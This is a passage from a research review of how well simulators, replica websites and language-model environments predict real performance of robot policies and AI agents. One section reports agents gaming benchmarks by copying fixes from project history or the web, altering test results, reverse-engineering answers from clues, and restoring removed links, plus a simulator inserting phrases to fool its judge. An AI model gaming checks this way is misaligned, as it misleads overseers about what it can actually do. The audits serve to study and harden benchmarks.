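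The higher correlations are probably somewhat optimistic, because the team chose the best of 22 settings using the same nine models and the same room. But sliding is physically wrong for this robot, so removing it was justified whatever the correlation. Sliding also seems to have distorted the test more than the training. The three models trained with sliding averaged a real SPL of 0.61, compared with 0.55 for the six trained without it, though the two groups also trained with different amounts of noise.

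### Testing general-purpose policies

Many newer robot policies learn from recordings of people operating real robots and follow written instructions such as "put the cup on the shelf". Li and colleagues built SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes for testing such policies on two common robots. They fitted the simulated arm to the real one by system identification, put photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects, and copied real colours and textures onto the objects and the arm, but did not try to copy the real scenes exactly.

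The study used about 1,500 trials across both robots. On one of them, it compared six policies at picking up a can, moving one object near another, and opening and closing drawers. The average r was 0.924 and the MMRV was 0.056. A simpler method, which scores policies by how closely they predict recorded actions, had an r of only 0.308. However, three of the six policies were the same model saved at the beginning of training, 15% of the way through and at the end, and a spread in quality like this raises r.

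SIMPLER also correctly predicted how two policies would respond to a change in the real arm's appearance. In simulation, Octo-Base was much more sensitive to the arm's appearance than RT-1-X, and Li and colleagues found the same difference when they wrapped the real arm in gift paper. However, matching only part of a scene could make the rankings worse than no matching at all. In a test with three policies on the drawer tasks, the MMRV was 0.087 without any visual matching, 0.142 when only the background and drawer matched, and 0.050 when the arm matched too.

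SIMPLER did much worse in a later comparison with different policies, tasks and hardware. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* tested five newer policies on up to nine tabletop tasks while changing the lighting, the layout, the wording of the instruction or the object. The average r was 0.40 for SIMPLER, compared with 0.73 and 0.79 for two other simulators, VLA-Arena and REALM. On the real robot, unfamiliar objects hurt the policies most, followed by new layouts, and only REALM reproduced that order. Each policy had at most 45 real trials for each type of change, so the differences between the simulators are uncertain.

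### Scenes rebuilt from video

*PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) rebuilds real scenes from a few minutes of video and runs them in an ordinary physics engine. Four main policies were tested on six tasks, each in a different real scene and its simulated copy. Each policy had 20 real and 50 simulated trials per scene, with partial credit for steps such as reaching and lifting. The correlation (r) between simulated and real scores averaged 0.9, and the lowest for any scene was 0.81. On LIBERO, a popular hand-built benchmark, nearly all the policies scored between 90% and 95%, although their real performance ranged from poor to good.

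These results depended on briefly adapting every policy before testing, with 1,000 training steps on a mixture of its original data and about 350 simulated demonstrations from other scenes. Without this adaptation, the correlation was too low to rank the policies reliably. The problem was mainly visual. In a test of one policy on three tasks, replacing real images with simulated ones lowered performance by about 25%, while replacing real motion with simulated motion made no difference. *SimFoundry* reports an average r of 0.911 without any adaptation, and found that the r for PolaRiS was more than 0.59 lower under the same conditions.

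Too much adaptation also makes simulation scores less predictive. Jain and colleagues found that long training on the simulated data lowered the correlation. In the comparison of three simulators, ten demonstrations per task raised REALM's agreement with reality, but with twenty, REALM reproduced the effects of the changes less accurately than with none. The researchers attribute this to the policies overfitting to the simulator and becoming less sensitive to changes such as a reworded instruction.

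Most of these tests use rigid objects. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) tested policies on tasks that included packing a soft toy and routing a rope. For one toy-packing policy, success peaked after 5,000 training steps and had fallen considerably by 7,000, in both simulation and reality. A developer could have used the simulator to decide when to stop training, even though some of its success rates were wrong.

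A simulator that ranks policies well may still fail to predict which individual attempts will succeed. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) describes a case where the results of matched real and simulated trials had a correlation of about −0.05.

### How good is the real ranking?

A correlation also depends on the quality of the real scores. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) spread real testing across seven universities that owned the same type of robot arm. An evaluator chose any scene and task, ran two policies without knowing which they were, and recorded which did better. The team collected 612 comparisons of seven policies. To get a reference ranking, evaluators also ran the other five policies on each task, for a total of 4,284 real trials.

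Rankings from the paired comparisons matched the reference better than those from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 trials per policy, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. The reference used the same tasks as the comparisons, which gave the comparisons an advantage over the fixed test. Even so, a ranking from a few tasks in one laboratory may not hold elsewhere, so a simulator that disagrees with it isn't necessarily wrong.

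RoboArena has since become a reference for checking simulators. Scores in PolaRiS correlated with RoboArena scores at 0.98. Jain and colleagues warn that the six scenes in PolaRiS cover only a small part of what RoboArena tests, and leave out soft objects and complex contact.

### Can a video model grade a robot?

A video model can replace the physics engine. It receives the current camera images and the robot's next movements and generates the images that should follow. The policy chooses its next movements from those images, and the process repeats. This removes the need to build a scene or measure friction, but no rule in the program stops objects from changing shape or disappearing.

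Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind adapted the company's Veo video model to a two-armed robot in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025). They compared eight versions of a policy on five tasks, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and the study included more than 1,600 real trials in total. The simulator ranked the versions accurately, but the success rates it predicted were too low. The team also edited the images to add distracting toys, change the background or introduce an unfamiliar object, then recreated those scenes with real props. For the best policy, predicted and real success rates across these changes correlated at 0.86. All the policies did badly with unfamiliar objects, which made them hard to rank.

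The simulator also revealed dangerous behaviour. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a block quickly, and shut a laptop with scissors still inside when told to close it. The real robot behaved the same way when the team staged these scenes with props. But in one simulated video shown by Choromanski and colleagues, a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling another. Contact with small objects remained difficult to simulate, each attempt lasted only eight seconds, and people had to judge from the videos which attempts succeeded.

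Such errors don't necessarily ruin a ranking if they affect all policies equally. *RoboWorld* (2026) ran eight policies in a video model, which took about 100 hours on a high-end graphics processor, and reports a correlation of 0.989 with the RoboArena leaderboard. Other video models have done far worse. Jain and colleagues found that Ctrl-World often distorted contact so badly that people had trouble scoring the attempts. They also found that it clearly misranked the policies, with an MMRV of 0.22.

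*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven video models with five policies on 20 tasks. Its main reference was a physics simulator, in which the team ran 5,000 trials. The average correlation between success in the video models and in the physics simulator ranged from −0.31 to 0.60, while repeating the trials in the physics simulator gave 0.94. The difference from RoboWorld's result may be partly due to the method. Zhang and colleagues calculated a correlation for each task before averaging, and three of their five policies were versions of one model trained on different amounts of data. RoboWorld's correlation uses scores averaged over many tasks, so errors on individual tasks can cancel out.

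Errors are more serious when they depend on what the policy does. *MiraBench* (2026) describes a video model that was supposed to show a robot failing to lift a milk carton but showed it succeeding. The suggested cause is training data that consists mostly of successes. This kind of error helps weak policies most, because they fail more often. In *DreamTrue* (2026), which also used a physics simulator as its reference, the trend line for the baseline model was

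score in the video model = 0.919 × reference score + 0.087.

A policy that always fails would therefore score about 9%, while one that always succeeds would gain less than a point. Policies along this line are still ranked correctly, but their scores are closer together than their real success rates. DreamTrue's additional training reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

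Adding failures to the training data doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) found that recordings of new failures made a model less optimistic but also lowered its predictions for successful actions. Lowering the scores of all policies doesn't make a model better at telling them apart.

Video models are even less reliable at showing why a policy fails. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, a policy failed while grasping a small block in 66% of the reference attempts. In one video model, it failed while grasping in only 6% of attempts and while placing a block in 46%, so a developer would have worked on the wrong skill. In another task, turning a bottle by 20 degrees cut a policy's success from 100% to 0%. Four of the seven models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of 20 percentage points. Across 60 such changes,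 the models underestimated the effect 95% of the time.

A video model in which objects wrongly appear or merge can therefore help choose between policies of clearly different quality, if real trials have shown that it ranks similar policies correctly. It can also suggest dangerous situations to check on hardware. It cannot show that a policy is reliable, because reliability depends on the contacts and small changes that these models get wrong.

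### When policies train in the simulator that grades them

The high correlations for SIMPLER, PolaRiS and the Veo simulator all come from policies that learned from real recordings, with at most a brief adaptation to the simulator. Kadian and colleagues' models, by contrast, had trained at length to raise their simulated scores, and under the competition's settings their success rates in simulation barely predicted their real ones.

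Training in an imperfect video model can improve a real robot's performance. In *WorldArena 2.0* (2026), policies trained in two video models completed 25% and 30% of the steps in a real bottle-lifting task, up from 10% before the training. *PlayWorld* (2026) found that some policies had learned senseless actions that scored well only because of the model's errors, but these policies often worked well on the real robot anyway. With prolonged training, however, policies could overfit to the model and get worse.

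These studies show that the average policy can improve, but not that the simulator still ranks policies correctly. In Ariq and Ahmad's experiment, one policy collapsed, but its score in the learned model barely changed. A developer who has trained several policies in a simulator therefore can't rely on a correlation between simulated and real scores measured before that training, and needs to run new trials of the trained policies on real robots.

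Those trials can also help repair the simulator. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026), a humanoid robot training in a learned model to grab a box found a way to pull the box towards itself while its hand was still some distance away. The researchers ran this policy on the real robot and trained the model further on recordings of what happened. In the corrected model, the box no longer moved without contact.

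## What do replica software environments leave out?

Replica software does not have to model friction or wear, and a cloned shop can cancel an order by the same rule as the original. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) argues that the sim-to-real gap is therefore much smaller than in robotics, provided that the functions and state changes match. But builders omit features that matter, and sometimes leave in information that a real user would not have.

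### One task from start to score

Epoch AI's *OSWorld* examines a popular test of the same name, in which agents operate a desktop computer. Each of its 361 tasks runs in a virtual machine, a complete computer simulated in software. In one task, the user asks the agent to copy a screenshot from the desktop to the cursor's position in a document.

1. A program starts the virtual machine from a saved copy and adds the files for the task.
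2. It opens the document in the word processor LibreOffice Writer and presses the down arrow eight times, which puts the cursor on the ninth line.
3. The agent reads the instruction and works with the mouse and keyboard until it stops.
4. A script checks the finished document, for example against a reference copy, and gives a score.

Only the end state is scored, so an agent is not penalized for reaching it in an unintended way. The second step used to be unreliable because the key presses worked only if Writer had finished loading, according to XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), which describes fixes for about 300 reported problems in the test. If the keys were pressed too early, the cursor was in the wrong place, and an agent that followed the instruction exactly could fail.

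A replica website also needs a database. In *Fara-1.5*, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) recorded people using real sites and gave the recordings to a coding agent, which wrote the pages, server and database. The replica inbox belongs to an invented employee of a small IT firm, with consistent projects and calendar invitations. People then reviewed each site, usually three to five times. For tasks that change data, a program compares the database row by row before and after the attempt, and a language model judges whether the differences are the intended ones. The database then resets. Other developers use mock services, which return prepared answers, or have a language model make up the responses.

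Copying a whole commercial site is impractical, so builders copy only what the tasks need. *WebHarbor* (2026), a set of 153 replica sites made by 57 volunteers and their coding agents, starts from a list of the pages, data and actions each task requires. The builders add similar products so the right one doesn't stand out. In a pilot of 26 replicas, 13 had visual faults, such as pictures that didn't match their descriptions, and 14 had broken or shallow functions, such as buttons that did nothing.

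### Missing obstacles and missing help

Leaving out an obstacle raises the score, while leaving out something useful lowers it.

| Often missing from a replica | What can happen on the real system | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Changing pages | A site moves or removes the function the agent needs | Too high |
| Logins and bot checks | The site demands a code from the user's phone or blocks the agent | Too high |
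| Delays, outages and pop-ups | A form times out, or a cookie notice covers the button | Too high |
| Other people's actions | Someone books the last room while the agent compares prices | Too high |
| Hostile content | A page tricks the agent into buying extras or revealing data | Too high |
| Limited permissions | A colleague has to approve the payment | Too high |
| Permanent consequences | Nobody can recall a message sent to the wrong person | Mistakes cost nothing |
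| Functions the tasks don't strictly need | The agent finds another route through a menu or filter | Too low |
| Reference material and people to ask | The agent reads the manual or asks what the user meant | Too low |

Some builders put obstacles back into their replicas, as *WebForge* (2026) does with pop-ups, cookie notices and network delays. Hostile content usually has separate tests. *Harness Matters* (2026), for example, records each agent's actions on the web page itself, so it can also test commercial agents whose inner workings are secret. According to research cited in *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), manipulative designs steer agents more readily than they steer people, so a high score in a replica without hostile pages gives little reassurance that an agent can handle them.

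The final database doesn't show whether the agent asked before acting, as in the τ-bench example of the returned water bottle. Awadallah and colleagues therefore check separately whether the agent got the user's permission before an irreversible step, and discard training examples where it didn't.

A replica can also add difficulties that the live system doesn't have. On XLANG Lab's cloud machines, for example, LibreOffice at first took a minute to open. Finding out whether a replica is too easy or too hard overall therefore requires comparing it with the live system, not just listing what it leaves out.

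### Scores on live websites, then and now

For *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) built Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites, and had people grade six agents on it. OpenAI's Operator succeeded in 61% of tasks, Claude Computer Use 3.7 in 56%, and the other four in about 30%. Developers had recently reported success rates close to 90% on an older test, WebVoyager.

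WebVoyager also uses live sites, so that difference of about 30 points is not a gap between simulation and reality, though it is often taken as one. WebVoyager's scores were misleading because its tasks were easier and its automatic grading was too lenient. A simple agent that searched Google and opened a result solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager's tasks, compared with 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web.

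The gap has since closed for the best agents. Steel.dev's *Browser Agent Leaderboards* lists a top score of 97.0% on Online-Mind2Web and 93.0% for GPT-5.4. These results come from different graders and different software for controlling the browser, and both affect scores. An agent called Navigator scored 78.7% with human graders and 64.7% with an automatic one, and Awadallah and colleagues measured 83% for their own agent built on GPT-5.4. Smaller models still have a gap. Fara1.5-9B, which Awadallah and colleagues trained partly in replicas, scores 86.6% on WebVoyager and 63.4% on Online-Mind2Web.

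Scores on OSWorld have also risen. The best result was about 61% in July 2025, when XLANG Lab put human performance at about 72%. In August 2026, the best result was 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026).

Most tasks in Online-Mind2Web only require finding information, and Xue and colleagues left out sites with strong bot protection. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 153 tasks that change something, such as placing an order or applying for a job, on 144 live sites. A person first completed each task and marked the final request, which would submit the order or application. When an agent sends that request, the test records and blocks it, so even this live test leaves out the consequences of submitting it.

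The best of eight models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeded in 33.3% of tasks. GPT-5.4, which scored 93.0% on Online-Mind2Web, succeeded in 6.5%, largely because it gave up early. It took a median of four browser actions per attempt. Both models are now several generations old, so current ones may do much better. In a sample of 26 failed attempts by Sonnet 4.6, bot checks stopped eight and logins stopped five. Seven ended just before the final submission, and four involved the wrong product. A replica without bot checks or logins would still reveal wrong-product errors, but it would not reproduce the most common cause of failure.

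Live scores are hard to interpret too. *Get In, Decide, Prove* points out that failures on live sites combine the agent's limitations with the site's restrictions. In *WebHarbor*'s experiments, bot detection blocked about 38% of Online-Mind2Web's tasks. Live sites also change over time. When Xue and colleagues checked 650 tasks from the original Mind2Web, published in 2023, 47% were invalid or had outdated reference solutions.

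Neither *ClawBench* nor Xue and colleagues' study ran the same tasks in a replica and on the live site, so neither measures the sim-to-real gap directly. Training results give some indirect evidence. A small agent trained in WebHarbor's replicas performed about as well on live tests as the leading open-source web agents. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* also reports steady improvement from training in clones, but it cloned sites from WebArena, which is itself a set of replicas.

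### Answers left in the environment

Programming benchmarks often reuse real bugs. In SWE-bench, the agent receives a bug report and the project's code from before the bug was fixed, then writes a change to the code. The grader runs tests that failed because of the bug and others that should still pass. The bug has already been fixed in the real project, and some copies of the project included its later history. In one task from SWE-Bench Pro, a harder version, an agent searched that history, found the commit that fixed the bug, and displayed the full solution. This shortcut is a simulator artifact, because a developer fixing a new bug has no such commit to look up.

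In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain, of the programming software company Cursor, used an agent to audit 731 attempts at SWE-Bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. In 63% of its successes, the model had retrieved the fix, usually from the public web. When Jain removed the repositories' later history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score fell by much less than the share of copied solutions, so the model could probably have solved most of those tasks itself. Cursor's own model lost 20.7 points, and the older Opus 4.6 lost less than one.

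Sometimes the environment reveals that an answer exists. One task asked an agent to fix a 2019 bug in a program called jq, but the machine had a newer version of jq in which the bug no longer occurred. The agent concluded that someone had already fixed it and went looking for the fix.

Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, audited 3,810 passing attempts on five benchmarks. They counted an attempt as deliberate exploitation only if the record showed how the agent had cheated, that it had meant to, and that the cheating was relevant to the grade. On SWE-Bench Pro tasks that all the compared models had passed, the share of tasks with at least one such attempt rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5. Among OpenAI's models, it rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share then fell in both groups, to 11%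 for Claude Fable 5.1 and zero for GPT-6 Astra.

Access to the history and the internet may have differed between the runs, so Luo and colleagues don't attribute the fall to better-behaved models. The share also fell on the 36 tasks that both models passed, from 67% for Fable 5 to 11% for Fable 5.1, so differences in which tasks each model passed don't fully explain the fall.

Agents have also scored without doing the work in other ways:

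- **Altering the grading.** If the tests run where the agent can write files, the agent's files can change the reported results.
- **Working backwards from a clue.** In one task, the user revealed the first six characters of the correct answer. The agent invented an unexplained constant that produced a result starting with those characters.
- **Satisfying a weak check.** Some checkers look for a phrase or a file and accept it whether or not the task is complete.

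Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built an agent that searches tests for such weaknesses. It found 219 flaws in ten popular tests and reached near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. This shows that an agent could exploit the tests, but not that agents do so when asked to solve the tasks, which is what the audits by Jain and by Luo and colleagues examined.

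The next table adds *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), in the first row, and several audits collected in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026). Terminal tasks are those an agent carries out by typing commands.

| Tasks audited | Share affected | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1,860 terminal tasks | 22% | Agents told to look for shortcuts passed without solving the task |
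| 1,968 terminal tasks | 16% | Agents could pass without solving the task |
| SWE-Bench Pro | About 30% | Broken tasks |
| 138 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified | At least 59.4% | Tests rejected correct solutions |
| Tasks in 168 benchmarks | Over 25% | Flagged as faulty |

The shares aren't comparable, since the audits looked for different faults, and the 59.4% applies only to a selection of hard tasks.

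### A faulty checker or an unfaithful environment

A checker is faulty if it misjudges what happened in the environment, while an environment is unfaithful if the real system would have behaved differently or contained different information. When an agent copies a fix from a project's later history, the tests correctly pass the code because it works, so a better checker of the code wouldn't help. When an agent's files alter the test results, the checker is faulty because it accepts the altered results.

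Faulty checkers can lower scores as well as raise them. One OSWorld task asked for double spacing in two paragraphs, but the checker didn't allow for both acceptable ways of treating the blank line between them. Xue and colleagues cite recorded WebArena attempts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, of which people judged 55.1% successful while the rule-based checker passed only 30.8%. Since the attempts were the same, the whole difference comes from the grading. *WebArena Verified* leaves the replica sites unchanged but addresses such faults by reviewing all 812 tasks, replacing crude text matching and checking the database after tasks that change it.

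Regrading recorded attempts can expose a faulty checker, but measuring how much an unfaithful environment matters requires new attempts, either on the live system or with the suspected artifact removed. Removing the artifact can be difficult. One of Luo and colleagues' repairs removed the later history but left a copy of the hidden test elsewhere on the machine, and the agent read it in one of seven new attempts. When developers removed the links to the online project during the training of the coding model Qwen3-Coder-Next, agents learned to restore them.

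Cutting off the internet closes more of these routes, but it also removes help that working programmers have, so part of the 14-point fall Jain measured could come from losing legitimate sources. Jain prefers tasks from private projects, where an agent can search the web as it would in real work without finding the answer there.

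## Can a language model stand in for the environment?

Replica software needs code for every function an agent might use. A *language world model* avoids this by replacing the environment with a language model. The model receives a description of the tools, the history and the agent's latest action, then predicts the real tool's reply. The agent chooses its next action as if that reply were real. At the end, a second model often reads the whole record and decides whether the agent succeeded. No program has run and no database has changed, so both the replies and the reward are predictions.

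### A disk that exists only in the text

Suppose an agent is typing commands on a machine with 2 GB of free disk space and a 1.5 GB archive called old.zip.

| Agent's command | Correct reply | Free space afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Delete old.zip | Nothing, because a successful deletion is silent | 3.5 GB |
| Download a 3 GB file | A progress bar that reaches 100% | 0.5 GB |
| Unpack old.zip | An error: no such file | 0.5 GB |
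| Install a 1 GB package | An error: no space left | 0.5 GB or less |

A real disk keeps this count automatically, but a language model has only the text of the session, and none of these replies includes the amount of space left. The model has to work it out from the file sizes and a deletion that printed nothing. If dozens of commands separate the deletion from the attempt to unpack the archive, the model may overlook the deletion and reply with a normal-looking list of unpacked files, and the agent could not tell from that reply that it was wrong.

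*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Zuo, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives its model a similar problem. One prompt describes a machine with 2 GB free, where a large package must download completely but fail to unpack. Later commands must show that the temporary folder is full and that the downloaded file is still there. The prompt also lists 41 GB free in an earlier section, so the model has to work out which figure applies.

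Their model can do some of this bookkeeping exactly. In one session it predicted that a file was 53 bytes long by counting the characters in text displayed several commands earlier. But it can't reproduce every calculation, such as when a program draws random numbers from a given seed. There the model can get the format of the output right but not the numbers.

### ToolEmu and false alarms

Ruan, Dong and colleagues introduced ToolEmu, an early language world model, in *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (2023). They wanted to find dangerous behaviour without giving agents access to real email or bank accounts. One language model wrote the tools' replies, and another looked for risky actions in the record. People then judged that 68.8% of the failures it found could really happen.

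ToolEmu is accurate enough for finding failures, because a person can check each reported failure and discard the three in ten that are false alarms. That figure doesn't include dangers ToolEmu missed. Errors are a bigger problem in training, because nobody reads the many thousands of replies that shape a policy.

### Training a model to be the environment

ToolEmu used a general-purpose model. Zuo and colleagues instead trained two models, in three stages, specifically to predict how environments respond. They used more than 10 million records of agents interacting with real environments in seven domains: tool calls through MCP (a standard interface between models and software), web search, terminals, software engineering, Android phones, websites and desktop computers. For phones, websites and desktop computers, the models predict a text description of the screen.

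1. **Continued pre-training.** The model learned to predict recorded replies. It also read specialist text on subjects such as law and medicine, since simulating a hospital's records system takes medical knowledge.
2. **Supervised fine-tuning.** About 7,000 examples taught it to reason in writing before giving the reply.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The model predicted single replies. A judge model's scores made up 90% of the reward, and programs that checked for correct content supplied the rest.

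In the third stage, the simulator learned to exploit the judge by inserting phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", which earned higher scores. An agent would read such a phrase as evidence that its action had worked. The team responded with the programmed checks and told the judge to require an exact match wherever the history determined the reply.

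To measure fidelity, Zuo and colleagues collected 2,170 replies from real environments. The model under test reads the real history up to some point and predicts the next reply. GPT-5.2 then compares the prediction with the real reply and gives 1 to 5 points each for format, factual accuracy, consistency with earlier events, realism and completeness. With scores rescaled to 0–100, the larger model averaged 58.7, up from 54.7 before this training. GPT-5.4, the best of the other models, averaged 58.3. Search was the hardest domain, at 37.8. Newer general-purpose models may well score higher.

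This score is lenient in two ways. The judge accepts any plausible value for something the simulator couldn't have known, such as the contents of a file that existed before the session began. That is fair when comparing simulators, but an agent's task may depend on what the file contains. The simulator is also always given a real history, but in training it continues from its own earlier replies, so its mistakes can carry forward.

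A separate set of tests checks for the kind of failure in the disk example. The table shows how often each model passed.

| Test | Before training | Qwen-AgentWorld, larger model | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal: gives a suitable error when a command should fail | 65.7% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Terminal: stays consistent with earlier changes | 42.7% | 51.2% | 53.7% |
| Software engineering: gives a suitable error | 56.7% | 62.5% | 65.4% |
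| Software engineering: stays consistent | 31.7% | 57.1% | 61.9% |

Zuo and colleagues chose these cases because the correct reply depended on an error or an earlier change, so the failure rates would be lower across all replies. The rates are still high for a program meant to replace a computer.

### When an altered simulation trains better

Despite these errors, agents trained in the simulator improved on Tool Decathlon and MCPMark, which test agents on working software. Tool Decathlon covers 32 applications, and MCPMark has 127 multi-step tasks.

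| Test | Before training | Trained in the plain simulator | Trained with control instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool Decathlon | 32.4% | 31.5% | 36.1% |
| MCPMark | 21.5% | 24.6% | 33.8% |

The control instructions told the simulator to make tasks harder, for instance by returning occasional errors or spreading results over several pages. Real services may produce too few errors for an agent to learn how to recover from them. The instructions also specified the state the tools had to reach for the task to count as done. Zuo and colleagues attribute the plain simulator's poor results to having too little information to reply faithfully. The instructions may therefore have helped partly by making the simulation more accurate, and the experiment doesn't separate this effect from that of the added difficulty.

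The search experiment is a clearer case of useful distortion. The team built 1,000 fictional worlds, each based on a database of invented facts, such as a ranking of smartphones sold in 2029. An agent can't answer questions about such a world from memory and has no reason to mistake the invented facts for real ones. The simulator's search results included hints but not the full answer, so the agent had to open the pages.

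The trained agents then took WideSearch, a test in which they fill in tables with information from the web. The smaller agent's F1 score, which measures accuracy on individual table entries, rose from 34.0% to 50.3%, and a larger agent's rose from 70.1% to 74.0%. When the smaller agent trained with a live search engine instead, it reached 45.6% over the first 60 training steps.

This may be because the agents learned to open different numbers of pages. With the live engine, the short extracts in the search results often contained enough information, and the agent went from opening 2.5 pages per attempt to 1.5. In the simulator, it went from 2.5 to 4.0. Complete tables need details that the extracts leave out, so opening more pages helped on WideSearch. A perfectly faithful copy of the search engine would presumably have led the agent to open fewer pages too.

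This doesn't show that simulated search is better in general. A live engine can't return invented facts, so the two agents must have trained on different questions, which could account for some of the difference. Opening more pages also wastes time when the extracts already answer the question.

Fidelity still mattered in another study, in which Zuo and colleagues simulated 4,000 environments modelled on OpenClaw, a platform for agents that handle everyday digital work. Training in these environments raised an agent's scores on two related tests from 65.4 to 69.7 and from 47.9 to 55.0. When the general-purpose model Qwen3.6-Plus was the simulator instead, the scores were only 66.7 and 47.8.

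### Keeping the replies consistent

*Simia*, which Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) describe in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, has no stored database and relies on the prompt to keep its replies consistent. OpenAI's o4-mini receives the tool descriptions, the history and one sample run, and writes each reply. It also decides at the end whether the agent succeeded. In one example, an agent asks for a customer's details and the model makes up a date of birth and a payment card, reasoning that plausible data is enough. The invented data works as long as later replies repeat the same details.

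*GTM* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model of 1.5 billion parameters to imitate more than 20,000 tools. Other language models wrote its training examples, which included longer conversations, where a reply depends on earlier ones, and calls with deliberate mistakes, such as a missing value. In tests, 86.7% of its replies in longer conversations and 86.1% of its replies to faulty calls passed every check. A language model did most of the checking. It assessed whether replies were coherent and error messages were helpful, but did not compare them with a real tool's output.

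Consistency also matters between attempts, because training typically compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones. If the same search finds a customer in one attempt and nobody in another, the difference in reward reflects luck. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mock Worlds, Real Skills*, therefore keep a list of all earlier calls and replies for each task. Before replying, the simulator checks the list for an equivalent call and reuses the answer if it finds one. The list averaged about 30 entries, so all of it fits in the prompt.

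Such a list can cause errors of its own when an action changes the environment's state. Suppose an agent looks up a customer's orders, cancels one and looks them up again. The two lookups are the same call, but the second reply should show the cancellation. A simulator that matches calls only by tool and arguments would still show the order as active. *CM2* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can make the same error, because it replays a recorded reply when a call matches exactly and has a model invent one otherwise.

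Zhang and colleagues also found that when feedback was noisy, rewarding each step separately sped up early learning, but training then collapsed sooner and more severely than with one reward per attempt. They think the frequent rewards amplified the noise, while a single reward averaged some of it out.

### Which tests were real?

In these studies, "real environment" sometimes means a live service and sometimes means the original code of a benchmark that is itself a replica.

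| System | What the model simulates | Tests of the trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Simia, from Li and colleagues | Office programs, and the tools of an airline and a shop | The coded environments of OfficeBench and τ²-bench |
| GTM, from Ren and colleagues | Search, document retrieval and a code checker | Live web search, a working retrieval tool and a program that runs the code |
| Mock Worlds, from Lyu and colleagues | Invented tools for about 15,000 invented tasks | The coded environments of τ²-bench and BFCL-V4, and live Google Search |
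| Qwen-AgentWorld, from Zuo and colleagues | Software tools and web search, among others | Working applications and web search tasks |

τ²-bench is the successor to τ-bench and also has simulated databases and customers, so a high score there shows that a skill carries over from one simulator to a stricter one. BFCL-V4, a test of tool calls, also uses coded stand-ins for services such as share trading. Both are still useful tests of a language world model, because their code can't accept a wrong call just because the reply would sound plausible.

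Ren and colleagues' tests are the most direct. Training with simulated search raised an agent's score with live search from 0.328 to 0.418. Training with the live tool raised it to 0.424, but each step took about six times as long. However, the simulator received the correct answers and based its search results on them, which probably made those results more useful than a simulator could produce for questions that nobody has answered yet.

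When GTM simulated a retrieval tool unlike any in its training, the agent's accuracy reached 0.34 by step 40 and then collapsed. Ren and colleagues attribute the collapse to accumulating errors. An agent trained with the simulator for 30 steps and the real tool for the next 70 did as well as one trained with the real tool throughout, but this saved only about 15% of the time.

Li and colleagues' result seems to favor simulation. They trained an agent on single-program office tasks and tested it on tasks that involve several programs.

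| Training | Tasks with two programs | Tasks with three programs |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| In OfficeBench's own code | 60.8% | 28.6% |
| In the simulator | 64.7% | 34.5% |

One reported case may explain the difference. When an action failed, the original code returned a short, fixed message, while the o4-mini simulator explained the problem, for example that an event overlapped with a lunch break. This made the simulator less faithful but more instructive. The agent was tested on the original code, which didn't give these hints, so what it had learned lasted without them.

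The benefit may be narrow, however. In *EnvACE*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter model trained with Li and colleagues' method. It scored higher than the untrained Qwen3-8B on τ²-bench (38.5% against 30.0%), but lower on BFCL-V4 (19.8% against 44.0%) and on VitaBench, which covers services such as food delivery (1.8% against 11.4%). Xu and colleagues were promoting a rival method and did not establish the cause. Within BFCL-V4, the trained model did better only in the "irrelevance" category, where the right response is usually to call no tool. It may have been bad at producing calls in that test's format. That would suggest narrow training was the problem more than false replies from the simulator.

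Lyu and colleagues' agent got better at using unfamiliar tools. Its scores rose from 15.0% to 34.5% on τ²-bench's airline tasks and from 28.1% to 42.6% on the BFCL-V4 tasks. But the training also included about 4,000 mathematics and search problems, and training on these alone raised the BFCL-V4 score to 37.9%, which is most of the gain. The invented tools contributed more to the airline result, but they helped little unless the task left out details that the agent had to ask the user for.

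None of these gains proves that a simulator is accurate. In Xu and colleagues' own method, the agent writes the tools' replies itself during training, so it can't learn anything new from them about how the tools work. The agent still scored 36.7% on τ²-bench, up from 30.0% before training. Lyu and colleagues found that a much larger simulator didn't produce a better agent. The tools in that study are invented, so the simulator has no real behaviour to match, and the agent can still learn general habits such as asking for missing details. Zuo and colleagues' specialised simulator did have an advantage when the agent had to learn how a particular program behaves.

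### When a failed call appears to succeed

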